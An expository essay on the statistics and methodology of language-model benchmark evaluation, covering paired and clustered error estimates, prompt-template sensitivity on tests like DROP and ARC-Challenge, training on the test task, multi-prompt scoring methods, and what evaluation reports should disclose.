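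Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing reduces error, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. On most tests, the paired error of the difference was about as large as the error of a single model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and makes the error about 30% smaller than in an unpaired comparison. Wang did not account for clustering. If the same rule holds for clustered errors, which is a guess, the error of a difference on DROP would be about 1.34 points, and a gap would have to be about 2.6 points to be significant. The 1.7-point gap between Llama and Claude would still not be significant ($z$ = 1.3), while GPT-4.1 nano's lead would be just significant ($z$ = 2.1).

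A clustered error is still necessary after pairing. Miller's version for paired scores applies the same sum over passages to the differences:

$$SE_{A-B,\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{i,c}-\bar{d})(d_{j,c}-\bar{d})}$$

where $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between the models on question $i$ about passage $c$. Clustering may matter less here than for single scores, because a passage that confuses both models contributes differences near zero. It still matters if one model is better at football reports and the other at history.

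Pairing works best when both models get the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that changing the prompt can change which questions a model gets right, so giving the models different prompts adds disagreements unrelated to their ability. These extra disagreements move the comparison toward the bottom row of the table above.

When two models are tested with different prompts, the template's effect on the average score also becomes part of the difference between them. A template that lowers each model's score by 2 points leaves the difference unchanged if both models use it, but if only one does, the difference shifts by 2 points, and neither pairing nor more questions will remove that shift. Even when the models share a template, its effect cancels only partly, because a template can suit one model better than another.

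Finally, a paired comparison requires each model's score on every question. Two published averages, like those for Llama and Claude, are not enough.

### Estimating the sources together

Recent studies measure several kinds of noise in one experiment. Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompt templates, three temperature settings (which control how random the answers are) and eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average score, and the prompt for only 2.7%.

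The prompt's small share of the variance is specific to a test with 200 questions and four templates. Adding questions reduces the noise from questions but not the shift in the average score from using one template. With 9,536 independent questions and a single template, the variance from questions would be 48 times smaller and the variance from the prompt up to four times larger, so the prompt's variance would be up to six times that of the questions. The ratio is smaller on DROP because its questions are clustered and carry much less information than 9,536 independent ones.

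Messing shows that error bars that leave out such a shift can be too narrow. He had language models judge pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, where people usually vote on them, and computed ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge with a single prompt. The intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra matches narrowed the intervals around the result of one particular setup.

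The estimate also depends heavily on which templates a tester accepts as reasonable. Messing excluded a fifth template, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because the software cut off many of the resulting answers. Keeping it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Rerunning the same prompt is an easy way to measure noise, but it usually captures only a small part of it. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts and five runs each. Averaging over any number of reruns could narrow the interval for a single score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Reruns help more in a paired comparison. Wang found that once pairing had removed most of the variation from the questions' shared difficulty, randomness in the answers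 typically caused most of the remaining noise.

The clearest recent evidence on demonstrations comes from questions about videos. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), accuracy on one test ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which one of five demonstrations the prompt included. One of them appeared to raise accuracy by 16.1 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Accuracy varied much less among prompts with several demonstrations, by 4.2 points once a faulty set was left out.

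None of these experiments varied the passages, demonstrations and templates of a reading test together, so the errors of 2 to 3 points in the DROP example combine figures from different models and tests. A tester could replace these figures with estimates from a pilot run on the training split, using a hundred passages, four templates and four sets of demonstrations in every combination. Using several templates can also reduce the noise in the final score. If the standard deviation between templates is 1 point, each model's DROP score has an error of 1.67 points with a single template and 1.43 points when averaged over four. Assigning one of the four templates to each passage at random reduces the error nearly as much without extra runs. The remaining error comes almost entirely from having only 588 passages.

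## Comparing models that were tested with different prompts

Most tables that compare models from different companies put scores from different prompts in the same column. OpenAI's table has a column for the prompt, but the entry for every rival's model is "unknown". The rivals' scores appear under the heading "Other Models (Reported)", which means that OpenAI took them from published reports instead of running the tests. These are some of the DROP scores:

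| Model | Prompt | DROP (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unknown | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | assistant | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | unknown | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | assistant | 83.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | unknown | 83.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | unknown | 82.4 |

In the prompt column, "assistant" means that the system message, a line that comes before the test prompt, was "You are a helpful assistant." The column gives no information about demonstrations, template or scoring. Much of this information was public for Llama. Meta had described its DROP test as using three random training examples per question, with answers of at most 32 tokens. The score of 84.8 comes from a base model, which normally has no system message.

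Meta follows a stricter policy in its own comparisons. It aims to run every model, including rivals' models, with the same settings, and adapts the answer extraction to each model where necessary. But if a rival scores lower in Meta's run than in the rival's own report, and the rival's settings were comparable or "more conservative", Meta prints the rival's figure. This protects Meta from accusations that it tested a competitor badly, but it also gives the competitor the better of two results. If the two runs differ only in their templates, and the template moves a score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher score is on average about 0.6 points too high.

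### Whether such scores can be compared

The usual argument against ranking models by such a table has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The companies tested their models with different prompts.
2. A change of prompt can move a score by as much as the gap between the models.
3. Readers cannot work out how far the prompt moved each score, or in which direction.
4. Therefore the gap does not show which model reads better.

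Developers test their models with different prompts, but their setups sometimes overlap. For DROP, Meta and OpenAI both used three examples and both report F1.

How much a prompt can change a score depends on the test. *OLMES* lists the scores that six published sources gave for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 7B has 43.2% in one source and 53.7% in another, and Llama 3 8B has 60.2% and 78.6%. Much of the difference arises because some sources have the model answer with a letter and others score the full text of each option. Testers face the same choice on BoolQ and RACE. On DROP, ordinary changes to the template and demonstrations probably change a strong model's score by a few points. That is enough to reorder the six models above, since only the top and bottom models differ by more than the 4.6 points that the previous section estimated for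 a significant gap.

The difference in prompts is not enough to close the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 59.5. A fault in the test setup could produce a gap that large, as the wrong stop sequence did on Hugging Face's leaderboard. But a company that publishes a score for its own model has a strong reason to look for faults that lower it.

Biderman and colleagues describe the pressure on developers to choose prompts that raise their own models' scores. Two self-reported scores are therefore probably both too high, and the errors would partly cancel in a comparison. How much they cancel depends on how hard each company tried to find such prompts, which readers can't see.

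Comparing ARC-Challenge scores from different sources can change which model ranks higher. Four of the six sources list both Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, and Llama leads in all four, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. But Falcon has 47.9% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and Llama has 45.9% in the Llama 2 paper, so a reader who compared these two scores would put Falcon ahead. Four of the 12 ways to pair scores from different sources reverse the order.

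The argument is therefore sound for small gaps but weak for large ones. Lambert similarly calls comparisons between laboratories "directional at best". He cites undisclosed prompts, as well as differences in the software that runs the models and in the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning.

### One template for every model

The simplest remedy is to give every model the same prompt. Differences in score then come from the models or from how well the prompt suits each one, and testers can compare the models question by question. HELM, *OLMES* and the LM Evaluation Harness do this by default.

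Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, choose the template by following whatever procedure the developers of large models agree on. If developers don't agree on one, they use the test's official code, then the procedure that most testers agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put developers first partly because many developers do not release their models, so other researchers can get comparable scores only by copying the developers' procedure.

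A shared template can suit one model much better than another. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models on ARC-Challenge without demonstrations, in the two common forms. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Full-text answers | Letter answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

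The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their scores differ. Mistral leads Llama by 6.6 points in the full-text form and by 29.6 with letters. GPT-NeoX's score looks mediocre in the full-text form and close to chance with letters. Biderman and colleagues remark that if letters had been the standard when they built GPT-NeoX, they might have concluded that its training data was worthless.

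*OLMES* tests each model with both the multiple-choice and cloze forms of the questions and keeps the better score. This corrects for the largest known difference but doubles the computation. The method is practical because there are only two forms, whereas no tester can run every possible wording and separator.

Developers also tune models to popular templates. According to Biderman and colleagues, some fine-tuned their models to match the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to its separator tokens. This tuning raises a model's score without improving its reading comprehension.

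### Models that have trained on the test's format

Developers can train a model to suit a test's format without intending to cheat. Many now add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best scores on well-known tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The model is trained on questions like those in the test, but not on the test questions themselves.

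They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones, when developers had begun to report such practices. Larger training runs produce better models, so they fitted a formula that allows for computing power:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to pretrain it, $c_e$ is the amount of computation below which models only guess, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. $\theta$ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on the math test GSM8K.

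One adjustment is to give every model the same practice before testing it. In one study, researchers fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 questions from the training splits of other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically significant.

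A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data, and the copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After they fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

They also changed only the form of the answers. The table gives the estimated gap between newer and older models, in points.

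| Test | Full-text answers | Letter answers | Letter answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The 6.8 and 7.3 above are two estimates of the same gap. The newer models were better at answering with a letter, but apparently no more knowledgeable than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Memorized test questions would have helped in both forms of the test.

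None of these is a reading test, but BoolQ and RACE use the same two forms, so the problem probably affects them too. On DROP or SQuAD, the same problem would arise with a model that has practiced giving short answers copied from a passage. Demonstrations should narrow the gap by showing the unpracticed model the expected form of answer, but they would help much less than fine-tuning on 100,000 questions.

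The adjustment requires access to a model's weights and a separate training run for each model. It can also hide a real advantage, since a model that can already answer questions is more useful to someone who won't train it further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people seldom use base models without adapting them, so performance after adaptation matters more. That reply is weaker for finished assistants, although the researchers report similar results for 36 of them.

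### The best prompt for each model

Another approach is to search for a good prompt for each model and compare the best results. A team building a product around one model will tune its prompt anyway, so the model's best score is closer to what the team will get than its score on a template that happens to suit another model. Lambert adds that it is far easier to lose performance with a prompt than to gain it, which would mean that tuning mostly removes avoidable losses.

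Voronov and colleagues found that models seldom share their best templates, so a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a 2026 master's thesis, reports a similar result for templates used in training. It compares two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned on dozens of datasets with several templates each. The two models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets, and the same worst template on about 43%. With five or six templates per dataset, random choice would produce agreement on roughly 20%, so the models agreed more often than chance would explain, especially on the worst template.

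Older evidence is more encouraging about reusing templates across models. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022), researchers chose templates with one model and used them on another. The chosen templates scored below the average template in only one of 64 combinations of models.

A template that works well for one model is usually better than average for another, but it is rarely the best. In Voronov and colleagues' tests, templates in the top ten of 30 averaged 90% of the best template's score, which is a loss of 8.5 points for a model whose best score is 85. A template chosen for one model is therefore good enough to avoid very low scores on another, but not to decide which of two models with close scores is better.

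The more serious objection to searching for each model's best prompt is that the resulting score depends partly on effort and luck. A company that tries 50 prompts on its own model and two on a rival's will usually report a higher score for its own, even if the models are equal. Testers can deal with this by giving every model the same search and testing its best prompt on new questions. DROP's large training split makes this practical. Running 20 templates on 500 training questions takes 10,000 answers per model, about as many as one run over the 9,536 validation questions. Testers would then run each model's best template once on the validation split.

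### Scores over many templates

Testers can use many prompts instead of one and report how the scores are distributed. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions of 25 language tasks, which gave them roughly 200 usable versions per task. They then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per version.

They propose three ways to sum up a model's scores. The maximum is for developers who will tune one prompt for one application. The average is for developers who present a new model to the public. The combined performance score multiplies the maximum by a factor that falls as the average drops below it:

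$$\text{CPS} = \text{Max} \times \big(1 - (\text{Max} - \text{Average})\big)$$

On a task that asks for a rhyming word, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. The gap between Falcon's maximum and average is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would have a combined score of 0.57.

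The maximum is the least reliable of the three because the winning prompt's score is partly luck. With 200 prompt versions and 100 questions, luck could raise the maximum by up to about 12 points for a model with a true accuracy of 70%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the winning prompt on new questions.

Cost is the obvious objection to this approach. A hundred templates on DROP would take 953,600 answers per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cut the cost to that of two to four ordinary runs by estimating most of the answers. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a formula from school testing:

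$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

$\theta_i$ measures how well template $i$ suits the model, and $\beta_j$ measures how hard question $j$ is. If $\theta_i$ is 1 and $\beta_j$ is 0, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly. With a template whose $\theta$ is 0, the chance on the same question is 50%.

The tester first runs a small sample of template-question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. The software then fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results, predicts the chance of success for the untested pairs, and averages the actual and predicted results for each template. Some versions also use features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks, to estimate $\theta$.

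Two ordinary DROP runs produce enough answers to give each of the 100 templates about 190. An average over only those 190 answers has a standard error of about 3 points, which would hide most differences between templates. PromptEval's estimates are more accurate because they also use the other templates' results to account for which questions are hard.

The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* gives reason to doubt this. The thesis measured the gap between the best and worst templates on each question and over a whole dataset. On average, 54% of the gap on single questions disappeared in the dataset averages, because different questions had different best templates. PromptEval's predictions for single questions will therefore often be wrong. Its averages can still be good, and Maia Polo and colleagues found small errors when they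 compared them with complete runs.

The researchers recommend reporting quantiles of a model's scores across prompt templates. The median shows typical performance, the 95% quantile shows what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5% quantile shows what a user with no experience of prompting might get. They tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first under every template. The choice of prompt doesn't change which model comes first when there is a clear leader, but it may change the order in the middle of a ranking, since accuracy varied by around 10 points between templates within a typical MMLU subject.

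The remaining objection is that the score depends on which templates the testers choose. Strange or unclear prompts lower the average and widen the distribution, and a company could pick a set that favors its own model. Mizrahi and colleagues partly answer this. Between 10 and 16% of their automatic rewrites were faulty, but leaving those in barely changed the ranking of the models (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99) when every model got the same ones. Statistics can't settle whether the templates resemble what users write, so testers should publish them along with the score.

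### Zero-shot instructions

OpenAI explains in the notes to its table why it prefers zero-shot prompts. It considers demonstrations and role-playing lines such as "You are an expert software programmer" to be holdovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions badly, and it thinks a plain request better reflects realistic use. A plain request also means that nobody has to decide which examples to use, how many to use or what order to put them in.

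The wording of the request can still change the score a lot. In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks, the model has to give a word without a given letter. When the instruction changed from "a word that excludes the letter" to "a word that lacks the letter", the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 19% to 81%. The same change lowered the accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The task seems to have had only 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet, but chance doesn't produce differences that large. These are small models from 2022, and Romanou and colleagues found that rewording affects more recent models much less.

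Reading tests pose a special difficulty because they have conventions for how to write an answer, such as "44" or "44 yards". A tester can describe the convention in the instruction, or use an LLM judge that accepts both answers. Demonstrations show the convention with less writing, which may be why OpenAI kept three of them for DROP while generally recommending zero-shot prompts.

This approach does not suit base models, so it cannot produce one table for both kinds of model.

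### What each rule measures

The four rules can put the same two models in different orders. Suppose that models A and B take a reading test under five templates, with these invented scores:

| Template | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 76 |
| 2 | 82 | 88 |
| 3 | 79 | 70 |
| 4 | 81 | 84 |
| 5 | 78 | 62 |
| Average | 80 | 76 |
| Best | 82 | 88 |

When both models get the same template, A scores higher with template 1 and B scores higher with template 2. B also scores higher when each model gets its best prompt, but A has the higher average score. If template 5 is the plain zero-shot request, A scores 16 points higher on it. These results are all correct, but they measure different aspects of performance.

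Model B is the better choice for a company that will write one prompt and use it a million times, but model A is better if customers write their own prompts, because B does very badly with some wordings. For a finished assistant, the zero-shot score best reflects how well it answers a plain request, provided that the scorer accepts natural answers.

Developers who follow a base model through pretraining want to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, so they need a fixed prompt that even a weak early version can answer. If they used the best prompt for each version, it might change from week to week, and they could mistake a better prompt for a better model. A shared template with demonstrations avoids this problem, and *OLMES* was designed for this use. Its full-text form shows progress before a model has learned to answer with letters.

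### What model reports do now

Developers still use demonstrations in the tests they report for base models, but they don't all use the same number. The table shows the settings for three reading tests that both Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have used. The institute's figures come from its OLMo reports and, for BoolQ, from the *OLMES* standard.

| Test | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI |
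|---|---|---|
| DROP | 3 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations |
| SQuAD | 1 demonstration, plus the question history | 5 demonstrations |
| BoolQ | none | 5 demonstrations |

The settings differ for every test, so none of the scores can be compared directly. Meta used one example for QuAC and none for RACE, where it listed the answer options and compared the probabilities the model gave to their letters.

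Reports on instruction-tuned models now largely omit short reading tests. Meta's notes give no settings for its instruction-tuned models on DROP, SQuAD, QuAC, BoolQ or RACE. The only reading tests they cover for these models are long-document tests such as ZeroSCROLLS, which were run without demonstrations. On MMLU, Meta reported these models' scores both with five demonstrations and with none, so readers can compare them with either kind of published result.

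Lambert's 2026 list of frontier tests consists of professional tasks that models carry out from start to finish, such as repairing software, and includes no reading test. Anyone comparing how well two current assistants read will therefore seldom find suitable published scores for both, and will usually have to run a reading test themselves.

### What a report must disclose

A score is reusable if another tester can repeat the measurement closely enough to add a new model to the comparison. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to release their test code. If they can't, they should publish the prompts, the generation settings and the method for extracting answers, and describe how much they tuned the prompts and on which models and questions. Publishing the prompt alone isn't enough, because the same prompt can give different scores with different stop sequences or scorers.

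For a reading test, the whole record fits on half a page. This one is invented:

```
Model:          Example-70B, base version, March 2026
Test:           DROP, validation split, all 9,536 questions
Demonstrations: 3 from the training split, new draw for each
                question, seed 42
Prompt:         one complete prompt attached, spaces and line
                breaks included; no system message
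Generation:     most probable token at each step; stop at a line
                break; at most 32 tokens
Extraction:     the whole output counts as the answer
Scoring:        token F1 with DROP's number rule, and exact match
Software:       name and exact version; task file attached
Prompts tried:  4, on 500 training questions; best one used
Result:         F1 81.3, standard error 1.3, clustered by passage
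Answers:        all 9,536 outputs and their scores attached
```

A description of a conversational test should also state whether the question history contains gold answers or the model's own. For a multiple-choice test, it should state the format of the options and, if the tester scores the full text of each option, how the scores were adjusted for length. Even these basic details are sometimes missing. Two of the six sources for ARC-Challenge scores in *OLMES* left the length adjustment unclear.

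Reports probably omit the number of prompts tried more often than any other item. Lambert says that no laboratory discloses which public tests it tuned its models on and which it held back. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a score came from a single attempt or was the best of 50.

Biderman and colleagues note that researchers also often cite an earlier paper's setup instead of fully describing their own, and that paper may cite a third. Many of these chains end at Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, which describes its prompts thoroughly but was released without code. Other researchers have since changed the procedure in ways the GPT-3 paper doesn't cover.

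Generation settings belong in the test record because using the same settings for every model can lower some models' scores. Lambert notes that Qwen's developers warn against always choosing the most probable token with their reasoning models. A tester who did this for every model, to treat them equally, would underrate Qwen's reasoning models.

The saved answers are the most valuable part of the record because they let researchers compare two models question by question, compute clustered standard errors and apply a different scorer later. The LM Evaluation Harness can save every output with its score, so keeping the answers takes only storage space. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can test it again with a new prompt, but anyone with the saved answers can still check whether it lost points for the format of an answer such as "44 yards".
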